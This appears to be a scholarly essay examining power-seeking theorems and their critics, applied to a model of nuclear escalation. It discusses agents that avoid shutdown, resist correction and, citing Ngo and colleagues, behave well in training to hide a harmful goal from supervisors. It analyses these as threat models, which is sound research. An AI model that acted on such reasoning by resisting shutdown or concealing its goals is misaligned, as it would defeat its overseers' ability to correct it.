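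*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example from Pac-Man. The player can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. A utility function that gives these outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0 respectively favours dying. But there are six ways to assign the three values, and dying gets the 10 in only two of them. In the other four, the best outcome is a fruit, which the player can reach only by staying alive.

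A claim that one action is better than another holds "for most reward functions", in Turner and colleagues' sense, if every orbit contains at least as many reward functions for which the first action is strictly better as reward functions for which the second is. The definition also covers orbits of probability distributions over reward functions, for cases where nobody knows exactly which reward function a planner has.

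The theorems give each permutation the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a note that people might be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. So "most" in the theorems refers to a count, and reading it as a probability requires a further argument about where real goals come from.

### The two main results

One of the main results compares actions by the options they keep available. Each policy determines how much time, suitably discounted, the planner will spend in each state. Multiplying these times by the states' rewards and adding the results gives the policy's value, so a list of all the possible sets of times after an action fully describes what the planner can still do. If the list for one action contains a relabelled copy of the list for another, the first action is optimal at least as often across each orbit and leads to at least as much POWER for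 most reward distributions.

This options result holds at every discount factor, but only under certain conditions. Its claim about optimality requires that the states beyond the two actions can be reached only through those actions or equivalent ones. Its claim about POWER requires that the planner can't return to its starting point after taking the action with fewer options. The larger set of options must also contain an exact copy of the smaller set, and Turner and colleagues admit that such symmetries are hard to find. If the route to the larger set is one step longer, the planner arrives later and the copy is no longer exact.

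The other main result applies to a planner that maximises its average reward over an endless future, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1. This average depends only on the planner's final destination, which can be an end state or a cycle that it repeats forever, and not on the length of the route or the rewards along the way. Turner and colleagues proved that if one set of destinations contains a relabelled copy of another, and neither set overlaps with the other or with the remaining destinations, then for most reward functions the larger set is at least as likely to contain the best destination.

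A fork shows why this is true. The left side has one end state, L, and the right side has three, A, B and C. The planner can't go back once it has picked a side.

If a reward function makes L the best end state, swapping the rewards of L and A makes A the best, so the planner should go right. Swapping L with B or C also sends the planner right. Every reward function that favours the left therefore has three partners in its orbit that favour the right.

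The partners are also all different, so none is counted twice. This is because each swap can be undone: exchanging L with whichever of A, B and C now has the highest reward restores the original. So at least three times as many members of each orbit favour the right as favour the left. With four different rewards, 6 of the 24 permutations favour L and 18 favour the right.

Turner and colleagues' theorem uses only one swap, so it guarantees only that the right does at least as well as the left. They asked whether many such swaps would guarantee a stronger tendency. Turner and Tadepalli proved that they would, and the three-to-one ratio comes from their result.

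People have worried most about how the theorems apply to shutdown. Designers often represent shutdown as an end state from which the planner can reach nothing else. If the planner could instead settle in any of several other states, most reward functions make at least one of them better than shutdown.

The fork also shows how weak "most" can be. Suppose a planner is equally content with three of the end states and dislikes the fourth. Its orbit has four members. In one, the disliked state is L, so the planner has a reason to go right. In the other three, it can do equally well on either side. The claim still holds, because one member prefers right and none prefers left, but three quarters of these planners have no reason to prefer the side with more options.

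The end-state result also leaves out any losses on the way to an end state. Suppose the best end state on the right gives a reward of 0.8 per step and L gives 0.7, but the next step to the right carries a penalty of 5 and the next step to the left carries none. A planner that maximises its long-run average reward goes right, because a single loss makes no difference to an average over an endless future. With γ at 0.99, it still goes right, since the better end state adds about 9.8 to its score and the penalty subtracts about 5. With γ at 0.9, the better end state adds only about 0.8 and the penalty subtracts 4.5, so the planner goes left. In a conflict, reaching a position with more options may require a war, and the end-state result does not count that war as long as it is temporary.

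Seeking POWER is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which moving to the state with more POWER is suboptimal for most reward functions. POWER is an average, so a few goals that gain a great deal from a state can raise its POWER even if most goals gain nothing. Turner and colleagues recommend care in applying the results outside clean forks like the one above.

### Planners that fall short of optimal

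These theorems assume that the planner chooses perfectly and can observe its whole environment. No real system chooses perfectly, so Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality. They treat a decision-maker as a procedure that takes a setting, such as a utility function, and gives a probability for each choice. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging its setting would switch its choice from the first set to the second. If there are n ways to do this, and no two settings lead to the same rearranged setting, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first.

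The argument is the same as for the fork, but it doesn't require the decision-maker to choose well. One example is a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man to the ghost only if the number is 1. The procedure involves no understanding of ghosts, but five of its six settings keep Pac-Man alive. A procedure that sends Pac-Man to the ghost at every setting isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

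Picking an outcome at random also counts as retargetable. In the fork, a planner that picked its end state at random would go right three times out of four. By this definition it tends to seek power, though it has no goals and places no value on having options. This makes the result very general, but it also means we can infer little from such a tendency about whether a system would give up anything for power or keep pursuing it despite obstacles.

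Turner and Tadepalli think the result is worrying because developers want AI systems that they can direct to many different tasks. As training methods improve, changing the reward should change a system's behaviour more reliably, and they speculate that this will strengthen the tendency to seek power. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner adds that the proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking rises with the amount of power at stake.

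### Agents that have been trained

Training is supposed to narrow down an agent's goals, so we might learn little about a trained agent by counting over all possible goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to account for this by considering only the goals under which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal. They call these goals training-compatible.

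Training usually leaves more than one such goal. In the game CoinRun, an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit everything the agent did. When testers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ran to the end instead.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. They assume that no state from its training is reachable from there. Rearranging the rewards of unfamiliar states therefore can't change how well a goal fits the training, so every rearranged goal is still training-compatible. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, a patient enough agent will prefer to carry on once the reward for shutdown is swapped with the reward for a state it could keep revisiting. This is because, in their model, the agent gets the reward for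 shutdown only once but can collect the other reward again and again. With n such states to swap with, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown, leaving ties aside, which means at least three quarters for three states and 99 percent for ninety-nine.

The authors list their assumptions and ask other researchers to relax them. Among other things, the agent must learn a goal, training must pick that goal at random from the compatible ones, the discount factor must be high, and no reward may be negative. Without negative rewards, continuing to run can never be worse than shutting down and earning nothing. Turner and colleagues instead treated shutdown as a state whose reward the planner keeps collecting forever.

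The result depends mostly on the assumption about unfamiliar states. If the agent can't reach any state it saw in training from the new situation, then training gives no information about what it values there, and the agent is in effect untrained. An international crisis would often violate this assumption. If a planner trained on peacetime diplomacy could still negotiate a return to peace, it could reach familiar states, and what it had learned about them would limit which goals it could have.

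### From keeping options to taking over

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that these theorems can't support the conclusions people draw from them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue it, and that many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. He points out that he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

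The argument that AI threatens human existence depends on the claim about permanent disempowerment, and Thorstad thinks that Turner and colleagues prove something else. Avoiding shutdown makes an agent harder to stop if it already has a harmful aim, but doesn't give it one. POWER, as Turner and colleagues define it, also doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. An agent that wanted to benefit humanity or save the whales would do better with more of it too.

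Thorstad is right about what Turner and colleagues proved. They only conjecture that far-sighted planners would tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, and they write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others. But their weaker conclusion still matters, because designers may be counting on switching a system off if it starts to misbehave for some unrelated reason. A planner could also start a war without wanting to rule the world, so concern about escalation doesn't depend on Thorstad's strongest claim.

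Thorstad next objects to the way the theorems count reward functions. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states he calls Dreamland, where the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem then implies that entering Dreamland is at least as good as staying out under most reward functions.

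If defenders of the theorems accept this, then offering every agent a Dreamland would be an easy solution to the problem. They can instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply. But if the number of states in Dreamland is no evidence of how attractive it is, then the fact that shutdown is only one state is little evidence of how attractive shutdown is.

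This is a serious problem for applying the theorems, because whoever builds the model decides what counts as a separate state. The three end states on the right of the fork could be three different peace settlements, or one settlement signed in three different cities. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but only three different settlements would give a real planner much reason to go right.

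### Gallow's and Tarsney's versions

According to *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow reached a more limited conclusion: if one assumes very little about an agent's designers, only a few instrumental goals are convergent. The agent will tend to preserve its options and current goals, and to leave less of the future to chance. Gallow doesn't think this amounts to seeking power over people. Disempowering humans might even close off options, since the agent would then have fewer others to interact with. And an agent that tends to preserve its options need not try to make them as secure as possible.

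Gallow also warns that some definitions of "power" make the question trivial. For example, if power means the ability to achieve your ends without giving anything up, then it is useful by definition.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to both Gallow and Thorstad. He thinks the claim that most goals favour power is partly right, and he looks for a version that depends on fewer assumptions. His agents move through a finite tree of choices and chance events towards a final outcome, rather than collecting rewards step by step, and any ranking of the outcomes is allowed. Each position in the tree gives an agent a set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about from there. He then considers a random agent, which maximises expected utility and gets its utilities from a random process. That process treats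 all outcomes alike, rules out no assignment of utilities, and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything.

Tarsney defines four ways position X could give more power than position Y, and works out how a random agent would choose between the two positions.

| Sense of power | X gives more power than Y if | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others as well | More likely to choose X than Y |
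| Interiority | X extends Y's set of lotteries in every direction | Almost certain to choose X |
| Permuted inclusion | X has more by inclusion once the outcomes in Y are relabelled | At least as likely to choose X as Y |
| Permuted interiority | X has more by interiority once the outcomes in Y are relabelled | More likely to choose X than Y |

Permuted inclusion is the sense closest to Turner and colleagues' counting, and it gives the weakest result. Tarsney shows why with an example. Going up gives an agent a one-half chance of outcome 1, a one-third chance of outcome 2 and a one-sixth chance of outcome 3. Going down lets it choose between two lotteries. One swaps the chances of outcomes 1 and 2, and the other moves even more probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2. Going down offers more options, but the extra one doesn't change any agent's choice. Agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome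 2 still go up, and those with the opposite preference would go down even without the second lottery.

Power by inclusion is harder to dismiss. It ranks neither being in Dreamland nor being outside it above the other, because the lotteries in each are different. It does rank survival above destruction, as long as a surviving agent could get the same result as destruction by doing nothing. Tarsney also uses inclusion and interiority to explain why information and general resources such as money or computing power are useful for so many goals.

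Tarsney agrees with Gallow that these results are elementary, but not that they are empty. If X is better than Y by interiority, the agent will accept some risk of a bad outcome for the chance of getting to X. If X is better only by inclusion, the agent may accept some risk, depending on its goal. How much risk it will accept depends on its utilities, and Tarsney leaves that calculation to future work. This is a serious gap when applying the results to escalation, because whether a planner would escalate depends largely on how much risk it would take.

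Most real choices, however, open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what random agents will do. For example, with four possible outcomes, one position might let the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving a one-third chance of each of the others. Another might let it raise the chance of any one outcome to one-half, leaving a one-sixth chance of each of the others.

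- If three outcomes are worth 1 to the agent and one is worth 0, ruling out the bad one gives it an expected utility of 1, and raising one of the good ones gives it 5/6.
- If one outcome is worth 1 and the other three are worth 0, ruling out a bad one gives it 1/3, and raising the good one gives it 1/2.

Which of the two positions gives more power depends on the agent's goal. An agent satisfied with most outcomes wants to be able to prevent the worst one, while an agent that values only one outcome wants to be able to bring it about. In a nuclear crisis, a planner that mainly wanted to avoid all-out war would look for different options from one that cared only about winning a particular province, even if both wanted freedom of action.

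Tarsney thinks his results are most predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which is worth having for almost any goal. They are much less predictive in a world of many powerful agents, where even the strongest can't hope for anything like absolute power and trying to gain more is risky. A rivalry between two states that can each destroy the other is closer to that world. He also leaves open when gaining power means taking it from someone else, a question the single-planner theorems can't settle.

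### Designers do not draw goals from an orbit

The strongest reason to doubt that the theorems describe real AI systems is that designers don't choose an AI's goals by shuffling rewards. They try to give it goals they approve of, test it, and correct it when it goes wrong. A count that weights every permutation equally ignores these efforts. In his earlier paper, Thorstad called this "designer neutrality" and observed that it shows at most that designers need to use some judgement.

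In 2026 Thorstad went further and argued that permutations of an agent's values are "motivationally inert". Suppose an agent prefers being shut down to every other option. Most permutations of its values would make it avoid shutdown, but it acts on the values it has. The permutations would matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He would rob her if his values were exchanged, but it isn't by luck that he has the values he does. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would multiply the permutations that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one.

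Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that, without other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under their conditions, but that we do have other information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They added only that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner is less cautious in his dissertation, where he infers from the claim that most goals conflict with ours that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". That inference assumes that real goals are something like a random draw, which the theorems don't show.

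Other writers have tried to supply the missing argument. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith concedes that training systems not to seek power in unintended ways might not be very hard if people actively try. He still expects the incentive to seek power to arise by default in systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives. His argument does not use orbits, but it assumes that the system's objectives are already problematic.

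Richard Ngo and colleagues suggest in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that training could strengthen a harmful goal. A system with a harmful long-term goal might behave well during training because it expects its supervisors to penalise it otherwise. The high rewards it earned would then reinforce that goal. If this is right, good behaviour in training is poor evidence of good goals, and Thorstad can't simply assume that a designer's corrections improve a system's goals. But the argument also begins with a system that has a harmful goal and understands its situation well enough to hide it.

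Krakovna and Kramar reply more narrowly that many goals may remain even after training has removed every goal that doesn't fit an agent's behaviour, and that designers can't tell the remaining goals apart by looking at the behaviour again. This seems the best of the replies, because CoinRun shows that it can happen. The reply supports uncertainty about what an agent wants in unfamiliar situations, but not treating all the remaining goals as equally likely. Training a system on a huge range of situations also leaves fewer of them unfamiliar.

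Tarsney leaves the objection unanswered. He acknowledges that he has given no reason to think future systems' goals will be anything close to random, and that these systems might have values that make them uninterested in power. He uses the theorems only to argue that if most goals favour power, developers who haven't checked an agent's goals shouldn't be confident that it won't seek power. He adds that even a 50 percent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

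### Evidence from trained models

Experiments have to settle whether trained systems pursue power when it helps with an assigned task, and some of the evidence in this debate comes from small game-playing agents. Thorstad describes one that learned to open chests with keys. In an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. It did this because training had led it to value the keys themselves, not because it was hoarding a resource it expected to need. Another agent learned to cut down trees as fast as possible where they were plentiful, and when researchers moved the agent to a new environment, it destroyed the forest there. Both cases support Krakovna and Kramar's point that training can leave an agent with an unintended goal, but neither shows an agent seeking power to achieve the goal it was given.

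Thorstad thinks that large language models are less prone to such errors, and his 2026 paper describes a test. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up the research, a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and it would not create unnecessary harm.

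The answer is evidence against the idea of a machine that takes its instructions literally and ignores everything else people care about. It is only weak evidence about power-seeking, because it comes from one conversation in which the model described what it would do and had no opportunity to do it. The proposal was also monstrous, and so easy to refuse. The theorems are about more ordinary behaviour, such as keeping access to a resource or avoiding being switched off, which a model might not recognise as wrong. A better test would give a model a routine task and some real means of acting, leave open a way to gain access or control that nobody had offered it, and compare its behaviour when the extra power would help with the task and when it wouldn't. That comparison would distinguish a model that seeks power to achieve its goal from one that gains it by chance, as the random Pac-Man player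 does.

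## Counting the options open at each rung

Applying the theorems to escalation requires modeling a conflict as a set of states. A simple invented example is a ladder with five rungs, from 0 (peace) to 4 (all-out war). A single planner, with no opponent, can stay on its rung or climb one rung at each step. It can stay on any rung forever, so all five are possible end states. The planner's goal assigns a reward to each rung. Because the goal is unknown, each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The discount factor is close to 1, so the planner's score depends almost entirely on where it settles.

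This planner is strange because it is equally likely to value all-out war or peace most. But the theorems count goals in much the same way, and we can use the ladder to see what follows from the counting alone.

### A ladder with no way down

If the planner can never descend, each climb permanently removes an end state. As in the earlier examples, the planner's POWER with n end states left is n/(n + 1).

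| Rung | End states still open | POWER | Share of goals best served by climbing further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (peace) | 5 | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 (all-out war) | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

POWER decreases with each rung climbed. Each of the five rungs is equally likely to have the highest reward, so leaving rung 0 is the best choice for four fifths of goals. A planner that follows its goal will usually climb, even though it loses POWER by doing so.

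To see how both can be true, suppose the planner can choose whether to start on rung 0 or rung 1. For a fifth of goals, rung 0 has the highest reward, and the planner can get it only by starting there. For the rest, the planner can reach the best rung from either start, and starting on rung 0 only delays it by one step. POWER is greater at the bottom because the lower start has a lasting advantage for some goals and the higher start has none for any goal. This is also a case of what Tarsney calls power by inclusion, since the planner can settle on any rung from rung 0 that it could settle on from rung 1. But once the planner has started on rung 0 and knows its goal, only the best rung for that goal matters, and for four goals in five that rung is higher up.

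Turner and colleagues found the same split in their example of a planner that must take a detour to seek POWER. The longer route leads to a state from which the planner can reach three end states, while the shorter route leads to a state from which it can reach only two of those three. The longer route gives more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but it is best for only a third of goals, those that favour the end state the shorter route leaves out.

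The four-fifths figure also has little to do with conflict, because the result about shutdown holds for any other single end state too. On the ladder, four fifths of goals are best served by settling somewhere other than peace, and the same share by settling somewhere other than all-out war. The average destination is rung 2. Quoting only one of these figures could make the planner sound warlike or cautious, depending on which was chosen.

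### When the planner can come back down

For a planner with a fixed and known goal, POWER is an average over goals it doesn't have. Open options become valuable to the planner itself if its goal might change or if it still has something to learn. In his dissertation, Turner gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified the reward badly. The designers can correct the reward immediately, but the equipment stays broken.

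We can calculate this kind of loss for the ladder. Suppose the planner climbs to its best rung, and its designers then replace its goal with an unrelated one. The planner is equally likely to be on any of the five rungs, so the best reward it can now expect is the average of the five POWER values, about 0.71. If it had waited at rung 0 for the correction, it could have expected 0.83.

If the planner can move down as well as up among rungs 0 to 3, but all-out war remains final, all five end states are open from each of the lower four rungs. Each of those rungs then has a POWER of 5/6, and only rung 4 drops to 1/2. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With γ at 0.99, that is at most 0.01 between neighbouring rungs from 0 to 3. An option-maximizing planner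 therefore loses almost no POWER by entering a crisis that it can leave at any time.

Real conflicts fall between these two cases. We can represent a threshold that is hard to restore, as Kahn thought the nuclear one was, by letting the planner move freely between rungs 0 and 1 and between rungs 2 and 3, but never back from 2 to 1. POWER is then 5/6 on the first pair, 3/4 on the second and 1/2 at the top, so it falls only at the steps the planner can't reverse.

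An irreversible step can reduce POWER only slightly if the ladder is long enough. Suppose the only one-way step on Kahn's 44 rungs is the nuclear threshold between rungs 20 and 21. The planner can reach 44 end states from below the threshold, for a POWER of 44/45, or about 0.98, and 24 end states from above it, for a POWER of 24/25, or 0.96. Crossing the threshold therefore rules out every outcome without nuclear use but lowers POWER by less than 0.02.

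This happens because the rewards are assumed to be independent, and the best of 24 independent rewards is nearly as good as the best of 44. But the 24 upper rungs are all kinds of nuclear conflict, so a goal that gives one of them a very low reward will usually give the others very low rewards too.

### Adding the cost of fighting

The first ladder also leaves out the harm of being at war. Suppose the planner receives a penalty at every step, and the penalty is 0.25 larger on each rung than on the one below. Rung 1 now gives its random reward minus 0.25, and rung 4 gives its random reward minus 1.

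Let x be the reward at rung 0. The planner stays there if no other rung offers more after costs. Rung 1 fails to beat rung 0 if its random reward is below x + 0.25, which has a probability of x + 0.25, or 1 once that sum exceeds 1. The same reasoning applies to rungs 2 and 3, while rung 4 can never do better than rung 0. Multiplying the three probabilities and averaging over all values of x gives the share of goals best served by staying:

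∫₀¹ min(1, x + 0.25) × min(1, x + 0.5) × min(1, x + 0.75) dx ≈ 0.66

The four quarters of the range from 0 to 1 contribute about 0.054, 0.138, 0.219 and 0.250. So the share of goals that favour leaving rung 0 falls from 80 percent to about 34 percent. Most of those goals favour moving up only one rung.

| Rung | Share of goals that settle there, no costs | Share with a cost of 0.25 per rung |
|---|---|---|
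| 0 | 20% | 66.0% |
| 1 | 20% | 25.9% |
| 2 | 20% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 20% | 0% |

The penalty has to continue for as long as the planner stays on the rung because, as at the fork, a patient planner gives little weight to a single loss. With γ at 0.99, a one-time penalty of 0.25 for each climb would be equivalent to only 0.0025 per step, and the shares would barely change.

The theorem about end states remains true after we add these losses because it permutes them along with the rewards. The arrangements therefore include one that swaps the losses for peace and all-out war, giving peace a loss of 1 and all-out war a loss of 0. In four fifths of the arrangements, some rung other than 0 has the smallest loss, and leaving rung 0 is more likely to be best than staying there. We can learn little from the theorem here, because the loss from a war comes from what the war destroys,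 and changing the planner's goal can't move that loss to another rung.

### Splitting a rung

All of these figures depend on dividing the ladder into five rungs. Splitting peace into four different settlements, each with its own independent reward, gives eight end states, four of them peaceful, and lowers the share of goals that favour leaving peace from 80 percent to 50 percent. Splitting all-out war into six states instead, according to which targets a country attacks first, raises that share to 90 percent, and 60 percent of goals then lead to all-out war. Thorstad used the same device when he replaced the shutdown state with Dreamland.

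Kahn's ladder has this bias because he wanted to distinguish between kinds of conflict. Of his 44 rungs, 24 lie above the nuclear threshold, so a naive count would place the best outcome in nuclear conflict for 55 percent of goals. Adding 56 distinct peaceful arrangements to the list would lower the figure to 24 percent.

Turner considers this objection in the blog post *MDPs are not subjective*. In the version he discusses, what looks like one state might be a million states that seem similar to us, which would make most goals favour going there. He says he used to accept the objection but now thinks it is wrong, because the agent's design and the dynamics of its task determine the model.

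This is a good reply for Pac-Man, where the program fixes what can happen on the screen. It is weaker for a planner in an international crisis, because its designers or its training must determine which differences between two ceasefires its model records. The reply also leaves open how similar the rewards of similar states are. If the four peace settlements always have the same reward, splitting peace changes nothing, and 80 percent of goals still favour leaving. If their rewards are independent, the figure is 50 percent. In most cases the figure would presumably lie somewhere in between, but finding it requires knowledge about the goals that the theorems were designed not to need.

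### An agent that wants only freedom of action

So far the planner has had some goal besides its options. A designer could instead reward an agent for having options. The usual measure for this is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about its state some number of steps later:

Eₙ(s) = max I(A; Sₙ | s)

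Here s is the present state, A is a sequence of n actions, and Sₙ is the state after those actions. I is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing the actions tells us about the resulting state. The maximum is over all probability distributions over action sequences. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), the agent selects the whole sequence in advance and observes the result only at the end, which makes the calculation much simpler.

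When every action has a definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, as *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) explains. On the one-way ladder, an agent at the bottom can reach all five rungs in four steps, so its four-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. It falls to 2.00, 1.58, 1.00 and 0 bits on the successive higher rungs.

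A common rule for such an agent is to compute the empowerment of each state it could enter next and choose the state with the highest value. At rung 0, staying gives 2.32 bits and climbing gives 2.00, so the agent stays. It will stay forever, because it has no other goal that would justify giving up an option. A planner with a random goal, by contrast, leaves rung 0 four times in five.

But the agent stays at rung 0 partly because the calculation counts the route to all-out war among the options open there, not because it values peace. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* warns that the action sequences used in the calculation can include many that lead to bad outcomes, though the agent need not carry them out. If an agent could descend the ladder but never climb it, the same rule would keep an agent that started in all-out war there permanently.

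Another version of empowerment would send the agent up the ladder. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, how much control an agent could have from a state, from effective empowerment, how much control its behaviour actually exerts. In the paper's example, a hiker who stays on a peak with many trails leading down has high potential empowerment, while one who walks down a different trail each time has high effective empowerment. An agent trained for effective empowerment learns a set of skills that lead to states as distinct as possible. Starting from the bottom of the ladder, it would learn one skill for reaching each rung, and if it chose among them with equal probability, it would end in all-out war a fifth of the time.

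Ji and colleagues report that researchers have trained agents for effective empowerment, or something close to it, in complex environments with continuous states. They know of no method that does the same in such environments for potential empowerment, the version that would keep a planner at the bottom of the ladder.

Empowerment also differs from a simple count of possible outcomes when actions have uncertain results. Suppose fighting at rung 3 is so chaotic that the conflict moves at random between three rungs whatever the agent does. Three outcomes are possible, but the agent can't influence which one occurs, so its empowerment is zero. Its POWER is 1/2, as if it had only one end state. If an option-seeking agent can't affect what happens at a higher rung, it gains even less there than the rung's position on the ladder suggests.

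Ji and colleagues proved that when an agent will receive its task later, higher empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for how well it can do on average once it learns its reward. The proof assumes a finite number of states and random rewards that treat all states alike. Even then, a state with more empowerment can be worse than one with less. In one of their examples, an agent can reliably reach either of two states from one starting point, or aim less reliably at any of three from another. The first starting point gives more empowerment, but the second gives better results over random rewards. They also proved that when rewards favour some states over others, an agent can have very high empowerment and almost no ability to adapt. An agent on the ladder has five options, but if its task depends only on whether all-out war happens, four of them are equivalent.

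The first climb removes a smaller share of the options if we count whole paths instead of final states. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) compares an empowerment-seeking agent with one whose goal is to occupy as many paths of actions and states as possible. On the one-way ladder, there are 16 four-step paths from rung 0, 15 from rung 1, 11 from rung 2, 5 from rung 3 and 1 from rung 4. The number of paths still falls with height, but the first climb removes only one path in 16, compared with one final state in five.

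If the model also recorded every attempt to climb beyond rung 4, every rung would have 16 paths leading from it, and none would appear to offer more options than another. *MDPs are not subjective* mentions a similar modeling choice, in which unrolling the states into a tree with the same number of branches everywhere makes POWER equal in every state. A model of conflict has to record some history, such as whether anyone has used a nuclear weapon, but if it treats every difference in history as a new outcome, it can't represent the loss of an option.

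### What a deadline does

Options are useful only if the planner has time to take them. Turner's dissertation formalises a game in which an AI system starts without knowing its objective and a human communicates it later. Suppose the planner is in that position on the ladder and will have a fixed number of steps left when it learns its goal. Only the rung it occupies at the end counts. The table lists how many rungs it could still reach from rungs 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, in that order. In the last column, it can also descend from rungs 1, 2 and 3.

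| Steps left | Climbing only | Descent allowed below rung 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 | 3, 4, 5, 4, 1 |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 1 |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

On the one-way ladder, a planner that will have four steps left when it learns its goal should wait at rung 0 (peace). With two steps left, it can reach three rungs whether it starts from rung 0, 1 or 2, so it loses nothing by waiting on rung 2. With one step left, rung 3 is as good a place to wait as rung 0. If it learns its goal only at the deadline, it can't move, and every rung is worth the same to it on average.

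The same thing happens to an empowerment-seeking agent that looks only a short way ahead. With one step of foresight, its empowerment is one bit on each of rungs 0 to 3, so staying and climbing are equally good until it reaches rung 3. If it broke ties at random, as the empowerment-seeking agent in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* could, it would drift up to rung 3 and stop there, one step below all-out war. With two steps of foresight it would stop at rung 2, and with four it would never leave rung 0. Its goal is the same in each case, but with less foresight it climbs higher because it can't foresee losing options that it would otherwise protect.

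Ordinary discounting has a similar effect. As γ approaches 0, only the next reward matters. A planner anywhere below the top of the one-way ladder can choose between two rungs for its next step, so its POWER is 2/3 on all four lower rungs. A planner that knows its goal climbs from rung 0 half the time.

When the planner can descend, a short deadline can give it a reason to climb. With two steps left, it can reach all five rungs from rung 2 but only three from rung 0. An option-seeking planner would move to the middle of the ladder and wait there. Ji and colleagues similarly found that the states with the most empowerment are central ones, from which many others are easy to reach. In their experiment with two rooms joined by a doorway, empowerment over a short horizon was high at the doorway and in the middle of each room, while over a longer horizon it was concentrated around the doorway.

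This is the best case on the ladder for an option-seeking planner to escalate. A state that expects little warning might raise its alert level because it could then fight or stand down more quickly. But the planner moves up only as far as the middle, and only if it can still come back down. With four or more steps left, rungs 0 to 3 are equally good again. Turner and colleagues object to empowerment partly because the choice of its horizon is arbitrary, and on the ladder that choice can determine whether the planner climbs.

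### Acquiring the means without moving up

A planner can also gain options without changing rungs. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) notes that an agent can increase its empowerment either by moving to a more empowered state or by changing itself or its environment. An experiment by Ji and colleagues combines the two. An agent starts at the bottom of a hallway with a key at the top, and it needs the key to enter some parts of the grid. The agent that maximises potential empowerment picks up the key and then goes to the centre of the room, from which it can reach the most places.

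Suppose the planner is at peace and lacks the forces to fight above rung 2. It can reach three end states, so its POWER is 3/4 and its four-step empowerment is 1.58 bits. If it acquires the forces for rungs 3 and 4 while staying at peace, it can reach five end states, and its POWER rises to 5/6 and its empowerment to 2.32 bits. If it climbed to rung 2 without those forces, it could reach only one end state.

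Knowledge can add options, just as forces can. Turner and colleagues note that a person could in principle choose a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say the person has the power to win. They therefore define a version of POWER for agents that don't know the best policy. In their example, an agent that knows how to reach three of five end states has the POWER of three options, and it gains the POWER of five by learning how to reach the other two. Military planning and exercises could similarly give a state more options without moving it up the ladder.

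The strength of the incentive depends on details such as how long building takes and how far ahead the planner looks. A patient planner that could build the forces at any time would gain nothing by building them early. But suppose building takes one step and the planner looks four steps ahead. If it starts without the forces, it can build them and reach rung 3 in that time, but not rung 4, so it has 2.00 bits. It has 2.32 bits if the forces are ready.

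The result here also depends on how we count outcomes. If armed peace and unarmed peace count as different outcomes and the planner can never disarm, then an unarmed planner can reach eight outcomes, three without the forces and five with them, while arming leaves it only the five. An option-seeking planner would then have a reason to delay arming, unless it can give the forces up again, as Ji and colleagues' agent can put down the key.

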